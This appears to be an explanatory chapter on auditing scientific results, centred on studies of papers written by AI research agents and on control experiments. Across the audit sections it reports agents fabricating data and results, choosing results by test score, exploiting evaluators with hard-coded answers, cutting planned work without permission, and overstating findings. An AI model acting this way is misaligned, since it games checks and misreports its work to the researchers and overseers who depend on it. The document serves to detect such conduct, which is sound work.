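With the original seed and environment, the strict rounding rule for comparing a paper with its log is a good starting point. With new seeds, the tolerance has to allow for normal variation between runs. Meng and colleagues scored each submitted solution five times and used the rule

tolerance = max(1%, 3σ / |mean|),

where σ is the standard deviation of the five scores, a measure of their spread.

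Suppose five new runs of the invented image classifier give accuracies of 91.1%, 91.5%, 90.8%, 91.3% and 91.0%. The mean is 91.14 and σ is 0.27, so 3σ / |mean| is 0.89%. This is below the 1% minimum, so the minimum applies. The paper's 91.4% is only 0.29% above the mean, so it passes, as would any accuracy from about 90.2% to 92.1%. That range is wide for a field where a gain of one point can be the main result.

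The rule can be fragile when scores vary more. One audited paper about scheduling database transactions reported a score of 3,311, but the repeat runs averaged 3,214, a difference of 3.0% that was just outside the tolerance. The paper would have passed with a σ of 33 but failed with a σ of 32, and five runs can't measure σ that precisely. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true σ is about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

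If the mean and standard deviation (σ) come from only five runs, an honestly reported result from one ordinary run would fall more than 3σ from the mean about 5% of the time. If the true mean and σ were known exactly, this would happen only 0.3% of the time. A result just outside 3σ is therefore a reason to do more runs before calling the number wrong.

A paper that reports its best seed will also usually satisfy the rule, because the best of five runs is on average only about 1.2σ above the true mean. The direction of the differences can help reveal this. Meng and colleagues found nine reported scores that missed the tolerance but were within 5% of the re-run, and all nine were better than the re-run. If the errors were random and independent, all nine would favour the papers only about once in 500 times.

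### What conference badges and checklists certify

Many computer science conferences let researchers with accepted papers submit their artifacts to a separate committee, which follows the researchers' instructions and tries to run the code. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes many of these conferences' papers, defines a set of badges to mark the outcome.

| Badge | What it certifies | What it leaves open |
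|---|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | The artifacts are in a permanent public archive | Whether the code runs |
| Artifacts Evaluated | Reviewers found the artifacts documented, complete and able to run | Whether they produce the paper's results |
| Results Reproduced | Another team obtained the main results, at least partly with the authors' artifacts | Whether a fault in those artifacts produced the results |
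| Results Replicated | Another team obtained the main results without the authors' artifacts | Whether both teams shared a mistaken assumption |

The third badge roughly corresponds to re-execution and the fourth to replication. Both require numbers to agree within a reasonable tolerance, not to be identical. Both badges usually cover a paper's main results, so a minor table may never have been checked. Shen and colleagues found that code can reproduce a paper's numbers without supporting its claims.

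NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, started a reproducibility programme in 2019. It encouraged authors to submit code, gave them a checklist, and invited volunteers to try to reproduce accepted papers. The checklist is now a required part of each paper. Authors state, for example, whether they report their settings, the variation between runs and the computing resources they used. Answering "no" does not automatically lead to rejection.

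A checklist shows reviewers what to look for, but authors fill it in themselves, so an auditor should treat each answer as another claim to check.

### How well AI agents reproduce results

Re-running code is tedious, so whether it becomes routine depends largely on whether AI agents can do it. CORE-Bench tests how well they can. In its hardest version, an agent receives a paper's code, data and basic documentation, and has to install the software, run the code and answer questions about the results.

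Scores were low in 2025. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists 35.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.7% for GPT-5, both in a harness called CORE-Agent. In June 2026, Nadgir and colleagues corrected errors in 15 tasks, dealt with the shortcuts and added new tasks. The resulting set had 39 tasks. The best agent solved all of them, and several others missed only one. GPT-5 scored 84.6% on the corrected tasks in a different harness, Codex CLI, so newer models account for only part of the improvement.

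Agents also save people time. In a randomised study by Nadgir and colleagues, five experienced researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, with and without an agent. Sessions without an agent took 2.1 times as long, and five of those 25 sessions hit the three-hour limit, compared with none of the 25 with an agent. The agent needed no human help in 19 of its sessions. The participants were also co-authors of the study, so a larger test with outside researchers would be useful.

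An auditor can't rely on an agent's confidence in its answers. Codex CLI agents solved 93% of CORE-Bench tasks in repeated runs but gave an average confidence of 32%. Their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

CORE-Bench is also easier than auditing because its tasks are biased towards work that already reproduces. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) attributes this bias to the tasks' source, Code Ocean, a platform for runnable research code. A good score therefore shows that an agent can get working research code to run, but not that it will recognise a result that fails to reproduce. Another benchmark, REPRO-BENCH, tests this more directly by asking agents to grade how well social science papers reproduce, and agents have done poorly on it.

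PaperBench is closer to replication than to re-execution because agents work without the original code. According to *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026), they have 24 hours per paper to write new implementations of 20 machine learning papers.

PaperBenchX, published in October 2026, extends the idea to 93 tasks in fields such as antenna design, chemistry and robotics. Experts first built a working solution to each task. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, earned 59% of the available credit on average but scored above 90%, the threshold for full reproduction, on only 13 tasks. On 71 tasks, none of the ten agents reached that threshold. Agents were better at setting up and running simulations than at producing results that supported the original paper's claim. For example, several ran complete simulations of a smartphone antenna without getting the reported performance.

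An agent's failure to reproduce a result from the text alone is therefore very weak evidence against the result. Suppose one claim in five is wrong, and the agent always fails on wrong claims but also fails on 86% of correct ones, as GPT-6 Astra did. A failure then raises the chance that the claim is wrong from 20% to only 23%. An auditor should start with the original code when it is available.

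### FabScore: 6,978 claims in 144 papers

Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in *FABSCORE*, used a coding agent to audit 144 AI-generated papers that came with code. The audit has four stages:

1. The agent extracts every numerical result from the tables and results sections, plus the label of each figure. Each counts as one claim.
2. It reads the code and existing logs, and settles any claim that these clearly support or contradict.
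3. For the remaining claims, it runs the relevant code. If a file is missing, it first tries to regenerate it.
4. It gives each claim one of six verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The code, logs or a new run support the claim | 50.0% |
| No code files | Nothing in the repository relates to the claim | 28.8%, together with the next row |
| Insufficient evidence | Some relevant material exists, but not enough to decide | |
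| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from the paper's description | 1.4% |
| Experiment fabrication | The code follows a different procedure from the paper's description | 16.8% |
| Result fabrication | The procedure matches, but the reported result does not | 3.0% |

The three kinds of fabrication add up to 21.2%. If a claim has several faults, the agent records the one that comes first in the order data, experiment, result. Missing code alone never counts as fabrication.

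The rates differ greatly between sources. AI Scientist refers to the original 2024 version, and MLR-Agent is a 2025 research agent. Agents4Science was a 2025 conference for papers with an AI as primary author, though people could help. FARS is the system that produced 166 papers in 417 hours.

| Source | Papers | Claims | Verified | Unverifiable | Fabricated | Papers with a fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
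| AI Scientist | 30 | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent | 30 | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| FARS | 30 | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

The overall rate of 21.2% depends heavily on this mix and isn't an estimate for AI-generated papers in general. Rejected conference papers supplied a fifth of the claims but half of the fabrications. The rate for accepted papers looks much lower, at 11.7%, but the agent couldn't settle most of their claims. Of the claims it could settle, 37% were fabricated.

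FARS had by far the lowest rate. Chen and colleagues suggest that its newer models and more elaborate design may be the reason, and that AI Scientist benefited from fixed datasets and code templates. The sources worked on different problems, so the comparison can't separate these explanations.

The most common cause of experiment fabrication, at 45% of cases, was replacing part of the experiment with a simulated or hard-coded value. One paper reported an 85.5% success rate on a task, but its script just set a base rate of 0.85 and added random noise. Reading the code exposed this, which a re-run would not have done. Wrongly implemented formulas or metrics caused another 24% of cases, and steps that differed from the paper's description caused 19%.

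Most data fabrications (65%) used synthetic data in place of the real data described in the paper. Among result fabrications, 86% contradicted logs or files already in the repository, and only 10% were found because a new run gave a different value. For example, one FARS paper reported a gain of about 10 percentage points when its own results file gave 2.2. An auditor can find many of these errors with little effort by reading the files before running anything. A language model sorted the fabrications into these categories, so the percentages are approximate.

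To test the verdicts, pairs of experts reviewed every fabrication that the agent had flagged in 30 of the papers. They confirmed 142 of 144, a precision of 98.6%. For 84% of those 142, they also confirmed the agent's label for the type of fabrication.

Chen and colleagues did not measure recall, because finding every fabrication by hand would have taken too much work. But their comparison of two coding agents suggests that recall was not high. The figures above come from Claude Code. On the same 30 papers, OpenAI's Codex flagged 337 fabrications, and experts confirmed 270. If the two agents divided the papers into claims in roughly the same way, Claude Code found at most 53% of the real fabrications (142 of at least 270), and its overall fabrication rate is probably too low. Codex would have found more, but one in five of its flags was wrong. Either agent could still add a lot to ordinary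 review, since AI reviewers at Agents4Science raised concerns about only 14% of the fabrications that FabScore found there.

### The Chain-of-Evidence audit: 75 papers from five systems

Meng and colleagues audited fewer papers under more controlled conditions. Five research agents worked on the same five problems in computer systems, such as routing data cheaply between cloud servers. Each agent used the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro and wrote three papers per problem. Every problem had an official scoring program, so the auditors could re-run each submitted solution and compare its score with the main score reported in the paper.

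They made three other checks. Language models read the code for violations of the task's rules, such as hard-coded answers, and separately compared the code with the paper's description of the method. Both verdicts came from a majority vote over several readings. For the third check, they looked up every reference in scholarly databases.

| System | Score matched re-run | Method matched code | Broke task rules | Invented references |
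|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12/12 | 14/15 | 0/15 | 0/337 |
| DeepScientist | 11/12 | 5/15 | 0/15 | 42/201 |
| AI-Researcher | 9/12 | 12/15 | 1/15 | 21/222 |
| AI Scientist, version 2 | 5/12 | 5/15 | 10/15 | 0/159 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5/12 | 3/15 | 0/15 | 3/196 |

The first column covers only 12 papers per system because one problem's score depended on the speed of the hardware.

The AI Scientist paper that reported 25.39 from an ablation run failed the score check by a wide margin, because its selected solution scored 22.79. Four of AI Scientist's seven failures came from reporting a number from the wrong run. One of the four made the result look worse than it was, so the system wasn't always picking the most flattering number.

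A score check can fail even when the paper reported its result accurately. Five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 solutions relied on helper files that were missing from the submitted package, so they crashed when the auditors ran them. The original scores may have been genuine, but nobody could confirm them from that package.

A paper with a good score can also describe a method that its code does not implement. The transaction-scheduling paper that narrowly missed the tolerance described a compact encoding for conflicts and a fast approximate cost model, but its code had neither. Across DeepScientist's papers, 11 of 12 scores matched, but only 5 of 15 method descriptions matched the code.

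ScientistOne did best or tied for best on every check, but Meng and colleagues built it, designed the audit and adapted the competing systems to the tasks. ScientistOne checks its own drafts for many of the errors that the audit counts, which helps its users but also makes the test favourable to it. Meng and colleagues warn against comparing AI Scientist with the others on task rules or methods, because its design fitted the tasks badly. The two audits aren't fully independent of each other, since Jiefeng Chen of Google is an author of both.

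People reviewed everything the audit flagged on scores, rules and references, but nobody systematically looked for errors it had missed. It missed at least one, in a ScientistOne paper. The task was to reorder a table so that a language model could reuse more of its earlier work. The submitted code moved values into the wrong columns, which raised the score but ruined the table. The scoring program accepted the result because it checked only the number of rows and characters, and it would accept it again in any re-run. Only one of five AI judges flagged the code, and the paper counted as clean.

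### Results from newer agents

The systems in these audits are no longer the strongest available. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer agents by asking each to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. The agents' instructions stated the integrity rules and required them to submit their code and logs. An AI judge then checked whether each follow-up matched the work behind it.

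Of the 135 papers, 114 failed. Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed, as did six of GPT-5.6 Sol's and four of Claude Opus 5.5's. None of the other six agents' papers passed. In 90 papers the text and code disagreed, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not completed. Only two contained hard-coded results, which suggests that this kind of fabrication has become much rarer than it was among the systems in FabScore, although the tasks and definitions differ.

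A single violation was enough to fail a paper. If meeting at least 90% of the requirements counted as a pass, GPT-6 Astra would pass on 13 papers and the next two agents on 9 each, but the other six would still pass on none.

These counts also depend on the judge, which was GPT-6 Astra itself. Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the papers with another company's model. That model ranked the groups of agents from different companies in the same order but passed twice as many papers, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the 84% overall failure rate.

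## Errors that remain when the code runs and the numbers match

A re-run repeats any mistake in the original code, data or choices. A reported score has three parts:

reported score = true performance + bias + chance variation.

Re-running an experiment with new seeds changes only the random noise in the result. Averaging many re-runs gives a more precise estimate of true performance plus bias, but it can't separate the two.

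Suppose 10% of the invented image classifier's test images are copies of training images. The classifier gets all of the copies right and 90.4% of the other images, so its accuracy is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 90.4% ≈ 91.4%. Every re-run will give about 91.4%, even though the classifier gets only 90.4% of new images right. Searching for images that appear in both the training and test files would reveal the problem. Control experiments can also expose many errors of this kind.

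| Error | What a re-run repeats | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | The same contaminated data | The order of processing steps in the code, duplicates across the split, the date when each variable became available |
| Wrong metric or formula | The same calculation | A separate calculation from the saved predictions |
| Easier or substituted dataset | The same convenient data | The size and hash of the loaded data, and a list of the datasets that were available |
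| Untuned baseline | The same unfair comparison | The number of settings tried for each method, and the baseline's usual score |
| Selection among many runs | The winning run | The scores of all runs, the selection rule, and a score on new test data |
| Code that exploits the evaluator | The same shortcut | The lines that actually execute and the files they read |
| Conclusion wider than the experiment | The same narrow result | The conditions tested, set against the wording of the conclusion |

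### Leakage in published research

Leakage was widespread in machine learning long before AI agents wrote papers. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected 22 reviews of errors in 17 fields, from medicine to political science. All 22 reported leakage, and together they identified 294 affected papers. The survey grew into a running list at Princeton University, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, which by May 2024 covered 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers. These counts come only from fields where someone looked for errors, so they don't give an overall error rate. Even for those fields they are probably too low, since most of the reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

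The survey divides leakage into eight types.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | The model's score comes from its own training data |
| Joint preprocessing | Researchers fill in missing values using the training and test data together |
| Joint feature selection | Researchers choose the input variables by looking at all the data |
| Duplicates | The same item is in both the training and test data |
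| Illegitimate variable | A model predicts high blood pressure from the use of blood pressure drugs |
| Temporal leakage | A model that forecasts the future trains on data from after the test period |
| Dependent samples | Images of the same patient are in both sets, but the claim is about new patients |
| Biased test sample | A study of autism prediction leaves out borderline cases, which are the hardest to diagnose |

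Research on predicting civil war shows that leakage can survive even when researchers share all their code and data. Several papers had reported that complex machine learning models predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 papers on the subject that used separate test data and came with complete code and data. Four had errors, and they were the only four that claimed complex models were superior. One had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, and another had used variables that stood in for the outcome.

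After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the four papers. In the fourth, their advantage in AUC (the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) fell from 0.14 to 0.01. The logistic regression models did this well even though researchers had designed them to explain past wars rather than predict new ones. Shared code allowed Kapoor and Narayanan to find and fix the errors, though sharing it hadn't prevented them.

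An agent that optimises a score can introduce leakage without intending to cheat. *LeakBench* (2026) tested agents that build models to predict patients' outcomes. The data included variables recorded after the time of prediction, which a doctor wouldn't have had yet. A simple algorithm that adds whichever variable most improves the validation score chose these variables, and language model agents often did the same. The validation score couldn't reveal the leakage, because the validation data contained the same variables.

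### Datasets and metrics that agents choose

Research agents often choose the datasets and metrics for testing their own methods. Luo and colleagues studied these choices in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist. They invented a task, sorting sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the agents' language models could not have seen it in training. Each rule combines several conditions, such as "exactly three triangles" and "the fourth symbol is red".

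The first experiment offered each agent 20 datasets of varying difficulty, under random names and in random order, and asked it to choose four. The agents could see the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for easier datasets. When The AI Scientist named its choices, 47% came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, a preference that would tend to make its methods look good. Without the previous scores, only 18% came from that level, close to the 20% expected from an even spread. Agent Laboratory mostly ignored difficulty and chose arbitrarily, taking the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice.

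The second experiment, which used flipped labels, tested whether the agents trained on test data. Luo and colleagues ran each agent 20 times and found no case of either using the test data during training. The AI Scientist's five runs on subsets or invented datasets scored between 80.3% and 100%, although a legitimate method could score at most 70% or 80%.

Agent Laboratory also made undisclosed changes in two runs. It scored 71% on a subset of the data when the ceiling was 70%, and 66% on a dataset it had invented. The second score did not look suspicious because it was below the ceiling. An auditor therefore has to check which data the code loaded even when the result looks modest.

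The third experiment tested whether the agents would choose a flattering metric. It used two versions of

weighted accuracy = Σwᵢcᵢ / Σwᵢ,

where cᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The weight wᵢ is the number of different shapes in the sequence for one metric and the number of different colours for the other. By flipping labels on sequences with many shapes or many colours, the researchers could lower either metric more than the other. An agent that wanted to look good would then report only the higher one.

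They found no evidence of deliberate misuse, but the choices of metric were still hard to justify. When the instructions listed the shape metric first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, whether its score was higher or lower than the colour metric's. When the colour metric came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist used neither metric in 16 of its 40 runs and reported others instead, such as F1 or training loss.

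A metric can also be wrong for the question even when the code calculates it correctly. In the dataset on premature birth, only 38 of 300 cases were premature. A program that always predicts a full-term birth would be 87.3% accurate without identifying any of them.

The two agents are now old, and Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) point out in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* that neither used a modern coding agent. Tests of newer models partly agree with the earlier results. In *SciIntegrity-Bench*, Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) gave seven models tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule of good research. None of the models looked at test data or reported only favourable metrics, but each of these problems was tested in only 21 runs, so the results are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 13%.

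When the data file was empty, all seven models generated synthetic data, though some disclosed it. When the instructions no longer pressured the models to finish, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%, but the models generated synthetic data as often as before. Telling models to be honest about obstacles may therefore make synthetic data easier to find without preventing its use.

Results from longer projects are less reassuring about how agents treat test data. Lee and colleagues collected 135 follow-up papers from nine newer agents, and the AI judge flagged 23 of them for using held-out data during development. Every agent had at least one flagged paper, though GPT-6 Astra had only one in 15. Some of the 23 cases may be milder than training on the test set, because Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-analysed the judge's verdicts on individual criteria and report that it almost never found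 a violation of those for test-set leakage.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes other problems that were much more common in a study of 800 runs by eight agents. In 68% of runs, the agent replaced the required metric with one that was easier to satisfy. In 69%, it took a shortcut such as circular validation, which means testing a claim in a way that can't fail. For example, an agent might test for an effect in data it had simulated with that effect built in. An AI judge assigned these labels. It agreed fairly well with experts overall, with 85% precision and 81% recall on 50 runs, but the paper doesn't report its accuracy for each type of error.

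### The best of many runs

Suppose an agent trains 20 versions of a classifier, all with a true accuracy of 90%, and reports the best test score. Chance makes the scores vary around 90% with a standard deviation of one point. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the reported score will be about 91.9% on average, even though no version is better than any other.

In general,

expected best score = μ + aₙσ,

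where μ is the true mean, σ is the standard deviation and aₙ depends only on the number of runs.

| Number of runs | aₙ | Expected best score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90.0% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 91.2% |
| 20 | 1.9 | 91.9% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 92.5% |

Rerunning the winning code with its original seed will reproduce the inflated score. Using new seeds removes the luck that came from training, but part of the score may also come from test items that happen to suit the winner. Removing that part requires new test data.

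Trying 20 versions is fine if the agent chooses one by its validation score and then uses the test set once. The winner's validation score will be too high, but its test score won't be, because the test score played no part in the choice. Luo and colleagues used their experiment with reversed test scores to check whether agents follow this rule. They used candidates from 20 projects for each agent and repeated each choice ten times. "Best" and "worst" in the table refer to the training and validation scores.

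| Agent | Candidate chosen | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Best | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist, version 2 | Best | 82% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist, version 2 | Worst | 0% | 49% |

The AI Scientist relied on test scores much more than Agent Laboratory did. The experiment doesn't show how much this inflates the results in their papers, because real test scores are rarely the exact opposite of validation scores. The papers usually wouldn't reveal the practice either, and an AI auditor that saw only the papers did about as well as guessing.

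*AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments on MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions in which agents can win medals. Choosing the final entry by test score instead of validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from picking entries that really are better, but an agent can't legitimately use the test scores to find them.

Selection can also be part of an agent's design. Miyai and colleagues' agent, Jr. AI Scientist, tries up to 50 changes to a method and moves on once one beats the baseline. If none of the changes makes any difference, the baseline's score equals the true mean, and the trials are independent, there is still a 68% chance that at least one of 50 will beat the baseline by two standard deviations or more. A paper from this kind of search needs a fresh test of the winning version.

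Newer agents also select among runs without being designed to. Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarise a 2026 case study, InnovationEval, in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their traces showed that they knew what they were doing. Little of the improvement remained without the selection.

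In statistics, the same problem produces false discoveries. If an agent runs 20 independent tests where no effect exists, the chance of at least one result with p below .05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for one compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result in 54% to 98% of runs, compared with about 5% for a valid test. The rate was 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 88% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Some agents tried to correct for the number of tests, but this didn't solve the problem, because they had also used the data to decide which tests to count.

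Because an agent is a program, an auditor can repeat its search as well as its final analysis. Gunsilius and colleagues reset the agent and run it again on many random subsamples of the data. They then calculate

λ = (how often the agent chooses this analysis when its result looks favourable) / (how often it chooses it overall).

The corrected p-value is λp. For example, if an agent chooses an analysis in 80% of the favourable subsamples but 40% of all subsamples, λ is 2, and a reported p of .03 becomes .06. In simulations, the correction brought the false-positive rate close to 5%. The method requires many agent runs and reasonably stable agent behaviour, and it doesn't cover choices by a person who keeps changing the instructions after seeing results.

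Agents don't always select in this way. On data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, GPT-6.1 Sol was almost twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 made the same choice every time. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes a test in which two agents were explicitly told to favour results that supported a given hypothesis. Their estimates barely changed. The share significantly below zero rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, with overlapping confidence intervals. One agent did change its stated verdict, in one run by loosening the significance threshold to accept a p-value of .10. A fixed hypothesis may leave less room for selection than an open request for a finding, but an auditor still has to compare the verdict with the estimates.

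### Untuned baselines

Even if two methods are equally good, the best of 20 runs of one will beat a single run of the other by 1.9 standard deviations on average. The gap grows if the agent tunes its own method and leaves the baseline at its default settings. Re-running both programs repeats the unfair comparison.

In one of the runs that Fei and colleagues examined, an agent compared a simple model for forecasting a building's heating and cooling needs with an LSTM, a type of neural network, and found that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. The arithmetic was correct, but the LSTM had barely learned anything. Its R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average, was 0.076, and the agent noted that values above 0.6 were typical. When the agent reviewed the paper, it called the main finding "uninterpretable" and asked for an extra simple baseline. It neither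 added that baseline nor retrained the LSTM, and the abstract still opened with the 22.4% figure.

An auditor can catch a poorly tuned baseline by comparing its score with published results. The trace should also show how many settings the agent tried for each method. If the agent tried 50 settings for its own method and one for the baseline, the difference in scores may be due to tuning alone.

### Code that exploits the evaluator

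Code can earn a high score from an evaluator, the program that scores an experiment, without doing the intended task. The table-reordering program scored high even though it moved values into the wrong columns.

Fei and colleagues describe two other cases. In one, the task was to learn how to solve a class of differential equations from training examples. For one equation, the task's documentation happened to give the exact solution, sin(πx). The agent wrote that formula into its code, never read the training data and got almost no error. The answer was right, but it was not evidence that a model had learned to solve equations.

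In the other case, an agent had to search for a way of reducing errors in a quantum computer. Its program contained a working search, but the search ran only under a setting that the evaluator never turned on. By default, the program output a stored answer, probably from an earlier search. Anyone who read only the search code would think the submission did the task. An auditor has to trace which lines run during scoring, or delete the stored answer and see whether the program can find it again.

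Exploits can also be mixed with real improvements. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a contest to train an image classifier to more than 94% accuracy as fast as possible. The scoring program measured Claude Fable's improvement over the previous record as 22.0%. Its best run without the changes that exploited the scoring was still 7.6% better than the record, so rejecting the whole result would have missed a real advance.

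### Conclusions wider than the experiment

A correct result may support only a narrow conclusion. Kapoor and Narayanan mention models that detected pneumonia in images from one hospital but performed worse on images from another. The original scores could be reproducible and still not support a claim about hospitals in general.

The test data can also be too small to support the conclusion. One of the 12 civil war papers reported that a model based on political theory outperformed several alternatives, but the test data contained only 11 outbreaks of war. The model's AUC was 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.95, and its advantage over the alternatives was not statistically significant. Nine of the 12 papers compared models without a significance test or any measure of uncertainty.

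Agents can also draw broad conclusions without disclosing that they did less than they had planned. Lee and colleagues read the traces of 64 runs and found that in 21 of them the agent had reduced the scope of the work without permission. In 58, it had checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four variants of a method at two settings, but its launch script included only one setting for them. It then built a completeness check from the same script, so the check showed all 41 runs as complete even though four planned experiments had never started. Comparing the results with the original plan would have revealed the missing experiments.

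In 78% of the runs that Fei and colleagues analysed, the agent overstated its findings and played down negative results. In 82.5%, it identified a critical flaw during its own review but left the conclusion unchanged. An auditor who has the trace can therefore start by searching it for criticisms that the agent wrote down but never acted on.

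## Control experiments and sanity checks

A control experiment changes one part of a study and compares the outcome with what should happen if the claim is true. A negative control removes something the result should depend on, so the effect should disappear. If the invented image classifier still scored 91.4% on blank images, it could not be recognising what the images show. A positive control adds a known effect, which the method should find. Other controls change something that shouldn't matter, such as the random seed, and the result should stay about the same.

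### Eight controls and what they reveal

| Control | Procedure | Expected outcome | What a surprise suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Reassign all labels at random and repeat the whole pipeline | A score near chance | Information about the test labels reaches the model |
| Constant or random predictor | Score a program that always gives the most common answer, and one that guesses | A score well below the reported one | The class balance or the metric explains the score |
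| Input removed | Blank out the part of the input that supposedly matters, then retrain | A clear drop | The model relies on something else, such as an image's background |
| Randomly initialised model | Apply the same analysis to an untrained network of the same design | A much weaker finding | The finding comes from the data or the method, and not from training |
| Planted effect | Add an effect of known size to the data | The method finds it | The method is too weak, so its failure to find an effect means little |
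| Duplicates across splits | Find test items that also appear in the training data, remove them and rescore | A similar score | The model memorised part of the test |
| Fresh seeds | Repeat the experiment with seeds nobody used during development | Similar scores | The reported run was lucky, or someone selected it |
| Equal tuning | Give the baseline as many trials and as much computing time as the new method | The new method still wins | The advantage came from tuning |

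The errors a control can catch depend on how it is run. Suppose an agent picks the 20 most predictive of 5,000 genes using all its patients, and only then splits them into training and test sets. An auditor can expose this leak by shuffling the labels before the agent picks the genes, because the pipeline will still score above chance. If the auditor shuffles them after that step, the score will fall to chance and the leak will stay hidden.

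Shuffling also misses some kinds of leakage. A model that predicts high blood pressure from the use of blood pressure drugs will drop to chance on shuffled labels, because the shuffle breaks that link too. The right control is to remove the drug variable. Images duplicated across the training and test sets can also go undetected, because an ordinary shuffle usually gives the two copies different labels. To detect them by shuffling, the auditor has to give both copies the same random label. With ten equally common classes and copies making up 10% of the test set, a classifier that memorises its training images would then score about 19% (0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 10%), compared with 10% by chance.

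### A permutation test

Scores on shuffled labels vary by chance, so a single shuffle can't show whether the real score is unusual. A permutation test repeats the shuffle many times. Suppose an agent reports that its model predicts which of 100 patients will recover with 64% accuracy, and half of them did recover. The test has four steps:

1. Shuffle the outcomes among the patients, rerun the whole pipeline and record the score.
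2. Repeat this until there are m shuffled scores, for example 99.
3. Count how many of them equal or exceed the observed 64%, and call this number b.
4. Calculate p = (b + 1) / (m + 1).

If the 99 shuffled scores range from 38% to 62%, none reaches 64%, so p = 1/100. If three had reached 64%, p would be 4/100.

The formula adds 1 because the real labels are one of the possible arrangements. If the inputs had nothing to do with recovery, the real score would be one of 100 comparable scores, with a 1 in 100 chance of being the highest. A permutation test can therefore never give a p-value of zero, and the number of shuffles limits how small p can get. Reaching p = .05 takes at least 19 shuffles, and reaching p = .001 takes at least 999.

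The shuffle has to preserve the structure of the data. If each patient contributed several scans, the auditor should shuffle outcomes between patients and keep each patient's scans together. Computing time is a bigger obstacle, since 99 shuffles mean training the model 99 more times. The auditor can instead keep the original predictions and shuffle only the test labels, which takes seconds. This shows whether the predictions are related to the test labels, but a leak can create that relationship. A leak in the pipeline can raise the shuffled scores as well only in the full version, where the model is retrained after each shuffle.

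### Why the timing of a control matters

An author who has already seen the result can choose a control that it will pass. Suppose a result is false and each of five independent controls has a 60% chance of exposing it. If the author commits to one control beforehand, the false result survives 40% of the time. If the author runs all five and reports only one that the result passed, it survives 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). An AI agent can run all five in minutes, and the paper will look the same either way.

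An author can loosen the standard for passing a control after seeing the result. If accuracy drops from 91% to 70% on blank images, the author may call the drop substantial, even though the claim implied a fall to chance. A good plan specifies the control and the score that would count as failure before the experiment runs. If the result fails a control, it matters much less when the control was chosen, because the author had no reason to look for a failure. An auditor can also choose controls after receiving the paper, provided they report every control they ran.

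### Controls that changed findings about neural networks

Controls have been especially important in interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. Researchers rarely know the right explanation in advance, so they can easily mistake an artifact of their method for a discovery. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

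A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues used two negative controls. They replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer starting from the output layer, and checked whether the maps changed. They also trained networks on shuffled labels and compared their maps with those from normally trained networks.

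Two methods, Gradients and GradCAM, passed. Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps after the weights were randomized, so their maps provided little information about what the network had learned. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a trained model. Visual inspection was generally unreliable. With Integrated Gradients, for example, a bird's shape stayed visible after several blocks of the network had random weights, even though the positive and negative values in the map no longer matched the original.

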